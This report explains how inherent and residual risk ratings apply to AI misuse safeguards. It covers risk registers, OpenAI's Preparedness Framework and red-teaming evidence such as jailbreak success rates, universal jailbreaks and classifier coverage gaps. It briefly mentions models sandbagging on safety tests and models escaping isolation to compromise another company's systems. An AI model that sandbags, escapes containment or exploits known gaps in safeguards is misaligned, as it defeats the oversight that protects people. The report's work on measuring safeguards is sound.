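# Inherent and residual risk ratings when the effectiveness of AI safeguards is uncertain

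## How companies rate risk before and after controls

Inherent risk is the risk an activity would carry without safeguards, and residual risk is what remains with the safeguards as they actually work. Banks, public agencies and large companies estimate both for each serious thing that could go wrong, and they use the residual estimate to decide whether to proceed, spend more on protection or stop. A safeguard, which most texts on enterprise risk call a "control", is a measure meant to make a harm less likely or less severe.

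Developers of advanced AI models have adopted the practice. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of such developers, its members test whether a model has capabilities that could enable severe harm, apply safeguards if it does, and then judge whether the residual risk is acceptable for further training or release.

The State of Tennessee's *Inherent and Residual Risk*, a short government guide, compares controls to a water filter. Inherent risk is the water above the filter, and residual risk is the smaller pool that collects below. Anyone can measure the water on both sides of a real filter, but a company whose safeguards are already running has to estimate how well they work. It seldom sees what the risk would be without them, and if the harm is rare, it also sees little of what gets through.

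### A risk register entry

Companies keep their estimates in a risk register, a table with one row for each risk. Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) provide a template in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, written on behalf of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each row starts with the event, which Quinn and colleagues ask companies to describe as a whole scenario, with a cause and a result. "I'm worried about floods" is too vague to analyse, but an assessor can work with a hurricane whose storm surge floods the data centre, damages the file servers and costs the business revenue. "Misuse of the model" is also too vague. An entry for an AI model needs to specify who does what with the model, and what harm follows.

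The company next estimates likelihood and impact. Likelihood is the chance of the event, or the expected number of such events, over a fixed period such as a year. Impact is how bad the event would be. Quinn and colleagues multiply the two to get what they call exposure. In one of their sample rows, an employee loses a portable workstation that holds digital designs. The likelihood is 0.8 and the impact is 0.7, so the exposure is 56%, which they label "moderate". The row also lists a response (disk encryption, remote tracking and backups, for $275,000) and a named owner who is responsible for the risk. Many companies use a scale of words instead of numbers.

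That sample row has no rating for the risk after the response, although Quinn and colleagues say that a company may add one. Wolters Kluwer's *Incorporating inherent and residual risk in your risk assessment* (2024), an article by a supplier of audit software, has a row with both inherent and residual ratings. The risk is a cybersecurity breach, with "very high" impact and "moderate" likelihood, which makes the inherent rating "high". The row lists six controls, including multifactor authentication and data encryption. The assessor judges them "strong", and the residual rating is "moderate".

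The rating drops from "high" to "moderate" only because the controls are judged "strong". To justify that judgment, auditors evaluate a control's design effectiveness, which is whether it would work if it ran as intended, and its operating effectiveness, which is whether it did run as intended throughout the period. Wolters Kluwer cautions that a residual score is based on limited information until auditors have evaluated both.

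The last step is to compare the residual rating with the company's risk appetite, the amount of risk it has decided to accept. If the residual risk is within the appetite, the company can accept it and keep monitoring it. If not, the remaining choices, according to Quinn and colleagues, are to add controls, pass part of the loss to someone else (usually an insurer), or give up the activity.

### Where the standard definitions differ

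Four bodies of guidance supply most of the vocabulary. The general idea is the same in all four, but their definitions differ, so the same facts can lead to different ratings.

COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a private body sponsored by five American accounting, finance and audit associations. Its framework (COSO 2017) defines inherent risk as the risk to an entity in the absence of "direct or focused actions by management to alter its severity". On a natural reading, the baseline includes protections that management did not create, such as the criminal law or the difficulty of an attack. The framework also distinguishes actual residual risk, which remains after management has acted, from target residual risk, which is the amount the entity would prefer to bear given the actions that management has taken or will take. Teams can easily confuse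 the two in a spreadsheet by entering the figure their plan is supposed to achieve, which is a target, in a column meant for actual residual risk.

The plainest definitions are in *Operational risk* (2026) by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes guidance for banks and their supervisors. Inherent risk is the risk before considering controls, and residual risk is the exposure after considering them. The Committee expects banks to judge the effectiveness of the controls as a separate step between the two ratings, examining their design, operation and coverage. (For an AI model, coverage is the share of users, channels and models to which a safeguard applies.) The Committee wants limits on inherent as well as residual risk, and it describes assessments detailed enough for an independent reviewer to work out how the bank reached its ratings.

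Quinn and colleagues reproduce COSO's definitions in their glossary but prefer to work with "current risk", meaning risk that management has already addressed at least in part, because nearly every enterprise has taken some precautions. Their template also uses "inherent" more loosely. It labels the likelihood before any new response the "initial" assessment in a company's first cycle and the "inherent" assessment in later cycles. The later figures already reflect safeguards from earlier cycles, so an assessor who reduces them again for the same safeguards counts those safeguards twice.

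ISO 31073, the risk vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), has no entry for inherent risk. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) adopts this vocabulary without changes. ISO 31073 defines residual risk as the risk remaining after "risk treatment", which can include insurance or abandoning an activity. Two of its notes matter a good deal for AI. Residual risk can contain unidentified risk, and controls do not always have the effect that people intend or assume.

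Causal Capital, a blog on risk management, noted that ISO 31000, the guideline that the vocabulary accompanies, also omits inherent risk. It quoted a comment from the guideline's working group, which said the group had avoided inherent risk "like the plague" and chose to evaluate existing risk with existing controls. The blog's author thought this was a mistake, but a reader replied that a company that knows how well its controls work doesn't need a theoretical baseline. The dispute is still open, and AI models make it harder to settle.

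"Risk tolerance" can also mislead, because its definition varies. The Basel Committee defines it as the variation around a bank's risk appetite that the bank is willing to accept. In the ISO vocabulary, it means readiness to bear the residual risk. A risk described as "within tolerance" can therefore be somewhat above the risk appetite or well below it.

For an AI model, the most workable definitions are close to Basel's. Inherent risk is the risk if the safeguards under assessment were absent. This definition requires the assessor to list those safeguards, which helps prevent counting any of them twice. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the same safeguards working as they actually do, so the figure can't be based on plans or product descriptions.

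### The formula

Wolters Kluwer measures the total effect of the controls by how much they reduce the inherent risk. The usual formula expresses the same idea in numbers:

residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − effectiveness)

Effectiveness is the share of the inherent risk that the safeguards remove. The failure fraction, *q*, is the share that remains, or one minus effectiveness, so the formula shortens to residual risk = inherent risk × *q*. The value of *q* ranges from 0, when the safeguards remove all the risk, to 1, when they remove none and the two ratings are equal.

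Once the inherent risk is settled, the residual risk depends only on the estimated effectiveness of the safeguards, and it is very sensitive to that estimate at the high values developers like to claim. A safeguard that is 99% effective lets through 1% of the risk, while one that is 90% effective lets through ten times as much, though many assessors would call either one "strong". The same nine-point drop matters far less at lower values, where a fall from 50% to 41% raises the residual risk by less than a fifth. The effect depends on the size of the error relative to *q*, the share of the risk that gets through, so when *q* is 0.01, an error of one percentage point can double the residual risk.

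Errors in the inherent figure have a milder effect. If an assessor sets it 20% too low, the residual figure will also be 20% too low. The residual figure would be off by a factor of ten only if the inherent figure were too.

The *q* in the formula also leaves out the harm a safeguard does when it blocks legitimate activity. Causal Capital gives the example of a fraud check on sales that works at 50%. The business loses money on both the fraudulent sales the check lets through and the honest ones it stops. A safeguard that turns away legitimate researchers does similar harm. A single percentage also treats all events alike, so a safeguard that stops the many clumsy attempts but misses the few dangerous ones will look better than it is, unless the assessor weights the events by the harm they would do.

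### The safeguards on an AI model

Five kinds of safeguard do most of the work in ratings of AI misuse. They fail in different ways.

**Refusal training** teaches a model to decline harmful requests, using examples of good refusals or rewards for answers that human or AI raters prefer. The model keeps the capability to fulfill them, so a disguised request sometimes succeeds. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a few dozen harmful training examples can be enough to undo the refusals.

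**Classifiers** are separate models that screen what users send or what the main model produces, and can block it. They let some harmful exchanges through and block some harmless ones, and the developer must choose how to balance the two errors.

**Access limits** determine who may use a model and which of its capabilities they can use, for example through identity checks, tiers of approved customers or a staged release. They reduce the number of people who could use the model to cause harm, but offer little protection against someone with bad intentions who passes the checks.

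**Usage monitoring** searches records of model use for signs of misuse, so that the developer can investigate and close accounts. Much of it happens after the user's exchange with the model, so it may cut a harmful project short without preventing the first steps.

**Weight security** protects against theft of the model's parameters, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. A thief can run the model on other computers, where the developer's classifiers, access limits and monitoring don't apply.

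Developers usually combine several safeguards in layers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they test the layers separately to find each one's weak points, and together to see how the whole system behaves. Some developers and outside researchers have begun to explore structured ways to turn the results into estimates of residual risk. The formula takes only one effectiveness figure, which must summarise every layer, including how one layer's failure affects another.

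### An example

Suppose a developer offers a model to the public through a website and a programming interface. Its risk team expects 10 serious misuse events a year without safeguards. The board will accept at most 0.5 a year, or one every two years on average. The team claims the safeguards together are 99% effective and fills in the register as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | A user gets substantial help from the model with a serious crime and carries it out |
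| Likelihood without safeguards | 10 events a year |
| Impact | Serious harm to people outside the company |
| Inherent rating | High |
| Safeguards | Refusal training, classifiers, access limits, usage monitoring, weight security |
| Effectiveness | 99% |
| Residual risk | 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 events a year |
| Residual rating | Low |
| Risk appetite | At most 0.5 events a year |
| Result | Within appetite |

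The arithmetic is correct, and the estimated risk is a fifth of the board's limit. But the rating stays within that limit only if the safeguards are at least 95% effective, because they must reduce 10 events to no more than 0.5.

| Effectiveness | Events a year that get through | Against a limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.01 | Within |
| 99% | 0.1 | Within |
| 95% | 0.5 | At the limit |
| 90% | 1 | Twice the limit |
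| 80% | 2 | Four times the limit |

The team's claim is four percentage points from the level at which the decision should change. The developer will not soon learn from its own experience whether the claim is right. If serious events occur independently and at a steady rate, a developer with 99% effective safeguards has about a 90% chance of a year without one. With 90% effective safeguards, the chance is still about 37%. A first year without a serious event is therefore only weak evidence for the higher figure, and a poor reason to write "low" in the register.

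## Setting the inherent rating for an AI model

The developer in the example expected 10 serious misuse events a year without safeguards. "Without safeguards" can describe several situations, and an assessor has to choose one before making an estimate. The choice can determine whether a model stays within the board's limit.

### Three possible baselines

The no-safeguards baseline is the model with all the developer's protections removed: refusal training, classifiers, access limits, usage monitoring and weight security. Criminal law and the practical difficulty of committing the crime still apply. This baseline is useful for deciding how much protection a model needs because it doesn't depend on how well any safeguard works.

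The one-removed baseline keeps every safeguard except the one under assessment. It suits questions about a single safeguard, such as whether a classifier is worth its running costs or what would happen if it went offline for a week.

The no-model baseline is the world if the developer had never released the model. Some people would commit the crime anyway, with textbooks, search engines or another company's model. The assessor subtracts those crimes to get the added risk, which is the figure to use when asking whether a release makes the world more dangerous. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that estimates the risk without its AI assistant, with an assistant that answers every request, and with safeguards in place. The developer then subtracts the first estimate from the last to get the added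 risk.

Suppose that 4 of the 10 events in the example would have happened without the model, and that the other safeguards would let through 1 event a year if the developer switched off the classifiers. With all the safeguards running, 0.1 events a year get through, as the team claimed.

| Baseline | Inherent risk (events a year) | Residual risk (events a year) | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
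| No safeguards | 10 | 0.1 | 99%, all safeguards together |
| All safeguards except classifiers | 1 | 0.1 | 90%, classifiers alone |
| No model | 6 added | 0.06 added | 99%, all safeguards together |

The last row assumes that the safeguards stop the same share of each group, and that people who could have managed without the model go back to their other tools. These people still commit their 4 crimes a year, which no safeguard on this model can prevent.

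All three rows are correct, but they don't all lead to the same decision. If the safeguards turn out to be 93% effective, 0.7 events a year get through, which exceeds the board's limit of 0.5. The added risk is only 0.42 events a year, which is within the limit. A board that sets a limit therefore has to specify whether the limit covers all events in which the model helped or only the extra ones.

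The effectiveness figure also has to match the baseline. An assessor who applies the 99% from the top row to the 1 event in the middle row gets 0.01 events a year, a tenth of the true figure, because the middle row already includes the effect of the other safeguards. The one-removed baseline has another weakness when safeguards overlap. If refusal training and classifiers stop mostly the same requests, removing either one changes little, so each looks dispensable even though removing both could be disastrous.

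The no-model baseline rises as other companies release models. If several developers release equally capable models one after another, the first adds substantial risk and each later one adds almost none, even though the world is more dangerous than it was before the first release. OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), addresses part of this problem by fixing the baseline date. It measures biological and chemical capability by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. The policy also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

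The no-safeguards baseline is the best main entry in a risk register because it fits the Basel-style definition of inherent risk and gives every later estimate of safeguard effectiveness the same starting point. The added risk can go on a separate line.

### Does inherent risk mean anything?

Some risk specialists think nobody can estimate what risk would be without controls. Jack Jones, who created the FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) method for quantifying risk, argued this in the FAIR Institute's *Using the FAIR Model to Measure Inherent Risk*. He imagined a financial company that rates its cash management as inherently riskier than its staff cafeteria. A cafeteria without controls has no sanitation, no food preservation and no checks on who it hires. People could die there, which is arguably as bad as losing the cash. Jones struggled to find any business process that would not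 be high risk without controls, so the company could not use the rating to decide where to look first.

He also asked people who used inherent risk to describe their "no controls" environment. Every description still included controls, such as hiring rules or basic technology. Without knowing which controls the baseline leaves out, nobody can tell what the effectiveness figure measures. *The Inherent Risk Fallacy*, an article from the consultancy Paladin Risk, approvingly quotes Todd Perkins's view that inherent risk is "impossible to measure or even define".

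Jones proposed defining inherent risk instead as the risk that exists when key controls fail. A company would measure its current risk, identify the controls that matter most, and repeat the analysis without them, one at a time or in groups. In *A Solution for Measuring Inherent Risk*, Jones later offered a way to also keep the standard definition. The company assumes that the event will happen within a year and that nothing limits the damage. For a ransomware attack on a business with no backups, the loss is roughly the value of the business. Jones acknowledged that many other scenarios would produce the same answer. An AI developer would have a similar problem, because a weak model and a strong one could get the same worst-case rating.

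Defenders of inherent risk reply that a company can often calculate it. Causal Capital used the fraud check from its earlier example. A business that knows its total sales and its honest sales can subtract to find the fraudulent ones, without asking staff to imagine that the check didn't exist. David Tattam, a co-founder of the risk company Protecht, sees the rating as useful for understanding the worst case and how much depends on the controls. Public auditors also still use the concept. Auditors following the European Court of Auditors' methodology estimate inherent risk from their understanding of the organisation, and use a preliminary assessment to decide which areas need attention. Judgment may be good enough for choosing those areas, but a figure that someone will multiply by a failure fraction needs more support.

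Jones's objection is strongest when the baseline is unwritten and much weaker when the register lists the safeguards that the baseline leaves out. His own definition comes close to the no-safeguards baseline once a company removes all the listed safeguards as a group. But his method starts from a good measurement of current risk, which an AI developer usually lacks because serious misuse is rare. The number of requests its classifiers blocked doesn't measure how much misuse the safeguards prevented either, because some requests came from legitimate researchers, some people rephrased their requests and tried again, and others never tried because they expected a refusal.

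AI developers can test a version of their model that has no refusal training, with the classifiers switched off, whereas a bank can't operate for a month without controls to see what happens. Clymer and colleagues call this version the "pre-mitigation" assistant and specify that it answers all requests. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires testers to use a version with a negligible rate of safety refusals, which may mean building a separate variant.

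Such tests cover only part of the baseline, because they measure what the model can do but not how many people would use it to cause harm. Some protections are also hard to remove. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who filter dangerous material out of the training data, and a developer can't switch off that filtering in a finished model. If the tested version was trained on filtered data, the baseline already includes the benefit, so the assessor should not credit the filtering again as a safeguard.

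The tests can also be dangerous. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models that OpenAI was evaluating under reduced safeguards in July 2026 escaped their isolation and compromised another company's systems.

### How to estimate the baseline

The inherent rating combines three estimates: how many people would try to cause the harm, how likely each is to succeed with the unprotected model, and how much harm a success would do. OpenAI keeps the third roughly constant by limiting its framework to "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company whose risk register covers a wider range of events has to estimate the harm separately for each kind of event.

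Clymer and colleagues estimate the number of successes with two curves. A "time-cost curve" gives the chance of success for a given amount of time spent on an attempt. A "willingness to pay" distribution shows how long different people would persist. The assessor multiplies the number of people in each group by their chance of success, then adds up the results. Their example concerns novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. It counts only attempts on which a person spends more than two weeks.

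The table below does this for the developer in the example, using invented figures and assuming that 200 people a year make a serious attempt.

| Time spent | People a year | Chance of success without the model | Chance with the unprotected model | Events without the model | Events with the unprotected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 150 | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6 | 3 |
| 6 months | 40 | 4% | 10% | 1.6 | 4 |
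| 1 year | 10 | 18% | 30% | 1.8 | 3 |
| Total | 200 | | | 4 | 10 |

The totals, 4 and 10, are the figures from the baselines above. The people who give up after a month account for 2.4 of the 6 added events, twice as many as the people who persist for a year, because there are many of them and the model raises their chance of success fivefold. An assessor who considered only the most determined attackers would miss this increase. The table also uses the same 200 people in both cases, so the rating could be too low if more people try because a model can help them.

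Capability tests provide the evidence for the chances of success. One design gives one group a search engine and another group a search engine and the model, then measures how much better the second group does on part of the task. OpenAI's 2025 framework combines automated tests, which it runs on every covered model, with slower "deep dives" such as laboratory studies and testing by outside experts. The automated tests have pass marks set in advance, but they are only proxies, so experts have to estimate what a high score on questions about a crime implies about the chance of completing it.

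The number of attackers also comes largely from expert judgment. Any error in it changes the inherent risk in proportion, so if 400 people try instead of 200, the risk doubles. A range shows this uncertainty better than a single figure, and the register should record who supplied the range and why they chose it.

Capability tests often underestimate what a model can do. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform at its best, through better prompts, additional training or software that lets it use tools. If testers do this badly, they record a weaker model than the one attackers will use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, particularly for models whose capabilities depend on prompting, tools and context. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's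 capabilities. It also considers possible "sandbagging", where a model performs worse in a safety test than it would in real use. In that case, its framework calls for better elicitation or a cautious upper estimate.

In the example, suppose weak elicitation captures only half of the model's effect on each group's chance of success. The chances in the table fall to 1.2%, 7% and 24%. The total without safeguards falls by 30%, from 10 events a year to 7, but the added risk falls by half, from 6 to 3, because the 4 events that would happen anyway don't depend on the test.

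The error can be larger still if the company uses the result to decide whether to assess residual risk at all. Developers in the Frontier Model Forum typically evaluate safeguards and residual risk only if a model crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI put o3 and o4-mini, the first models it launched under its 2025 framework, below the "High" threshold in all three areas it tracked, according to their system card, which reports the models' safety tests. If such a finding is wrong, the company may never calculate the residual risk, rather than just entering too low a rating in the register.

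### OpenAI's scores before and after mitigation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) was the clearest attempt to put both ratings on a public scorecard. OpenAI planned to score each model twice in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the model's ability to act autonomously. The "pre-mitigation" score corresponded to inherent risk and the "post-mitigation" score to residual risk. Both used the levels low, medium, high and critical.

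To find the pre-mitigation score, OpenAI would test versions of the model without safeguards, including some it had trained further for the misuse in question, and look for what it called the "worst known case". It would then run the same tests on the model with its safeguards, again looking for the worst known case. In a sample scorecard with made-up results, the persuasion score fell from medium to low.

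OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below in every area, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. A model whose pre-mitigation score was high or above needed stronger protection against theft, however well its other safeguards worked. Most of those safeguards don't apply to a stolen model, so the inherent rating was the sensible one to use for security. The release rule was still in force in February 2025, according to OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025).

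OpenAI's four levels described what a model could do. They did not estimate how often harm would occur, so a fall from "high" to "medium" could not be used to calculate the safeguards' effectiveness as a percentage. OpenAI described the thresholds as speculative.

Version 2 of the framework, published in April 2025, dropped the second score. In its list of changes, OpenAI called repeating capability tests on the protected model "flawed". It gave little explanation there, but an example shows the weakness. Suppose an unprotected model answers 80 of 100 dangerous test questions correctly and the protected version answers 2. The drop shows that the safeguards work on questions in that form, but not how much effort an attacker would need to get the other 78 answers. The test also leaves out identity checks and account bans, which act outside the model.

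| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating without safeguards | Pre-mitigation score, from low to critical | Capabilities Report: High, Critical or neither |
| Rating with safeguards | Post-mitigation score from the same tests | Safeguards Report: evidence for each safeguard and an assessment of residual risk |
| Condition for release | Post-mitigation score of medium or below | For High models, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
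| Condition for further development | Post-mitigation score of high or below | For Critical models, sufficient safeguards during development too |

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework and made AI self-improvement a separate category, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical capability. An internal Safety Advisory Group now reviews both reports and recommends whether to release the model, and the company's leadership decides.

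The new method uses better questions to assess safeguards, but its standard is harder for an outsider to check. Under the 2023 rule, anyone who saw a post-mitigation score of "high" would know that OpenAI should not release the model. The new standard, "sufficiently minimize," has no such threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the High standard "super vague" and argued that the same words could apply to any level of dangerous capability.

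OpenAI began to change its approach again in 2026. In August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review at each stage and the use of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

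### Keeping the inherent rating visible

The inherent rating is still useful once a company has a residual one, even though the decision to release depends mostly on residual risk. Two models with the same residual risk can pose very different risks if their safeguards fail. The model in the example has an inherent risk of 10 events a year and safeguards that are supposedly 99% effective, which leaves a residual risk of 0.1. A much weaker model with an inherent risk of 0.2 and safeguards that are 50% effective has the same residual risk. If all the safeguards fail, the stronger model causes an average of 10 events a year, while the weaker one causes one every five years.

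The inherent rating also shows changes that the residual rating can hide. Suppose the developer's next model is more capable, its inherent risk is 40 events a year, and the safeguards are still 99% effective. The residual risk rises to 0.4 events a year, which is within the board's limit of 0.5, so the risk may still be rated "low" in the register. But the safeguards now have to be at least 98.75% effective to stay within the limit, up from 95%, so the margin for error has shrunk from 4 percentage points to 0.25.

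OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings rose in this way in 2026. On August 7, the company determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level, and it began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, which was the company's first at the Critical level. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, and rated it Critical. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated High. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, only a small group of vetted customers received GPT-6 Cyber at first, while OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Cyber to everyone in the same access programme.

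## Grading the evidence for refusal training and classifiers

The team in the example claimed that its safeguards were 99% effective and entered no evidence for the figure. Most of the evidence for refusal training and classifiers comes from red teaming, an authorised attempt to defeat a safeguard to measure how well it works. Red teams report refusal rates, hours of effort, dollar costs and counts of successful attacks. None of these is the share of inherent risk that the safeguard removes, so an assessor has to judge how large a percentage the results can support.

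### Three questions for each safeguard

The Basel Committee divides control effectiveness into design, operation and coverage. For an AI safeguard, an assessor needs separate evidence on whether it would work if it ran as intended, whether it ran, and whether it ran everywhere. A classifier that stops nearly every attack in a test may still have been offline for a week, or may never have screened the requests that reach the model through a reseller.

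| Question | Evidence for refusal training | Evidence for classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Would it work? | Attacks on the model with the classifiers switched off | Attacks on the complete system, plus the share of harmless requests that the classifiers block |
| Did it run? | Release records showing that customers use the version that testers attacked | Logs of outages, timeouts and changes of settings, plus regular test requests to the live service |
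| Did it run everywhere? | A list of every version on offer, including customised ones | A list of every route to the model, with test results for each |

Refusal training is part of the model, so checking that it was in place mostly means keeping track of model versions. A classifier can time out, and engineers have to decide whether to let the request through unscreened when it does. The logs should show how often that happened. A developer can also send known harmful requests through the live service every day and count how many get past the classifiers.

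One try per request is not enough for such a check. The research nonprofit FAR.AI sent the same harmful requests repeatedly to four models in its study *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The developers' systems sometimes blocked a request on one try and let it reach the model on another.

The same test measures coverage unusually clearly. The table shows how often each developer's system blocked a plainly worded harmful request before the model began to answer, averaged over the two halves of the test set.

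| Domain | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | 39% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | 6% |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Cyber | 100% | 88% | 0% | 0% |

All four developers screened heavily for biology, but only Anthropic did so in every domain. So a register entry for Gemini 3.1 Pro that lists "classifiers" as a safeguard against misuse in general would be wrong for most of the domains in the table. But a low figure doesn't prove that a domain is unprotected. OpenAI's system blocked almost no chemical requests at this stage, yet GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the chemistry attacks that Timm and colleagues tried, so another layer must have stopped them.

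The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes similar gaps. Some monitoring models cover only one category of harmful request, and even within a category, some systems answered certain malicious requests without any attack on their safeguards. The institute also warns about channels with looser rules, such as services that let customers train the model further. Anthropic disclosed its own coverage gap in 2026.

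A small gap in a classifier's coverage can decide a rating. Suppose a classifier removes 99% of the risk on the traffic it screens but screens only 95% of the traffic. Its overall effectiveness is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%. In the example, that leaves 0.6 events a year, which exceeds the board's limit of 0.5. The true number could be much higher, because people who want to misuse the model will look for the unscreened route.

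### Refusal rates on fixed test sets

A refusal rate is the percentage of harmful test requests that a model declines. It is easy to measure and to repeat on each new version of the model. But it depends on which requests the test includes and whether anyone disguised them, so it is easy to misread.

Timm and colleagues sent 360 undisguised harmful requests to each model, ten times each, and counted a request as answered if any of the ten tries succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one of the 360. An assessor who saw only this result would give the two models the same rating. But Timm and colleagues also attacked the models' safeguards, and found hundreds of reliable ways past Gemini's and none past GPT-5.6 Sol's.

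Refusal rates under attack are more informative. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to comply with a request its safeguards should stop. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

The tests behind that 41% and GPT-5.6 Sol's strong showing against FAR.AI's attacks counted different things, which is why the results seem to conflict. OpenAI gave its figures while describing improvements to the model itself, so they appear to leave out the classifiers that would have stopped some of the remaining requests. Timm and colleagues attacked the complete service and recorded a failure only when one technique worked on most of the requests in a domain. Neither result can replace the other in a risk register, because the 41% is evidence about refusal training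 and the FAR.AI result is evidence about the safeguards as a group.

A fixed set of attacks also gets easier to resist over time, because a developer can train its next model against the attacks that beat the last one. OpenAI uses regression testing to confirm that Astra resists jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, and it also runs new rounds of automated red teaming. The regression tests show that known vulnerabilities remain fixed, but finding others requires new attacks. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI bases its claim of greater robustness on both offline tests and a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing.

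A model that refused everything would have a 100% refusal rate, so that rate needs to be paired with a second measure. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the rate at which a model answers harmless requests on the same subjects, giving more weight to the harmful requests. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and one of its five tests uses common attack techniques. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, without safety classifiers. These conditions reasonably reflect what an attacker would face in each case, but they also mean that a gap between two models on the index may come from their classifiers, their refusal training or both.

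### Success per attempt

Some testers report how often a single attack succeeds. On Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, the newest models had these chances of a break within one attempt in early December 2026:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

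Subtracting 1.4% from 100% and entering "98.6% effective" for GPT-6.2 Astra would be misleading, because attackers can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 51% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts and about a 76% chance in 100. With a 2.9% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 95%.

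Real attempts are not independent, as the results of Gray Swan's November 2026 competition show. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, an average of more than 1,200 each, and broke a model 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. If everyone had a 2.8% chance each time, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 (about 26%) did.

Some participants probably made few attempts, and skill must explain much of the remaining difference in their results. The average success rate combines people who break models repeatedly with people who never do, so it overstates the typical attacker's success and understates a skilled attacker's. An assessor worried about a few capable people should look at the results of the best participants, who can still succeed when the average is low. Participants broke GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model in the competition, on 0.3%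 of attempts and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest, on 11.4%.

A "break" of a safeguard may also give an attacker less than they need, because a serious crime can require answers to dozens of questions, and a technique that produces one forbidden answer may fail on the next.

### Expert hours and bounties

For that reason, many testers look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards for most harmful requests in a domain. They usually measure how many hours an expert needs to find the first one.

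The UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the time of its report. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. In tests of the biological misuse safeguards on two systems released six months apart, an expert took 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier system and more than seven hours to jailbreak the later one. The institute found little relation between a model's capability and how well it resisted attack.

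Later results are roughly similar. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, describes how the institute's red team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

The hours spent on a jailbreak measure how hard it is to discover, but most attackers don't have to discover one if somebody else has published the method. The 10-minute result came from a vulnerability that was already public. The seven-hour result required a new technique, which the institute expects would take a novice far longer to develop. Once such a technique circulates, the novice may need only minutes. An assessor should therefore record the effort to find a jailbreak separately from the effort to use an existing one.

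Anthropic has published some of the longest tests of a classifier system. In their 2025 paper on the company's Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported more than 3,000 estimated hours of red teaming on a prototype. No participant found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests. A revised version let through 4.4% of a set of computer-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 86% without classifiers. The classifiers therefore cut successful attempts on that set by about 95%. This is a one-removed figure, because the model's refusal training was active in both cases.

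Anthropic then opened a version to the public for a week in February 2025, with a challenge of eight questions. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four of them passed all eight, one with a universal jailbreak. The version had changed since the first test, so the two results don't contradict each other, but 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak had not reliably indicated what a larger group would find. In a 2026 paper, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reported 1,700 hours of red teaming on a newer system. No attack drew answers to all eight of their target questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's.

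Bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report jailbreaks, test safeguards over months. Their results depend on the size of the prize, the rules and the number of participants. If a programme receives no valid reports, the safeguards may be strong or few people may have taken part, so the developer should publish the number of active testers and the hours they spent along with the number of valid reports.

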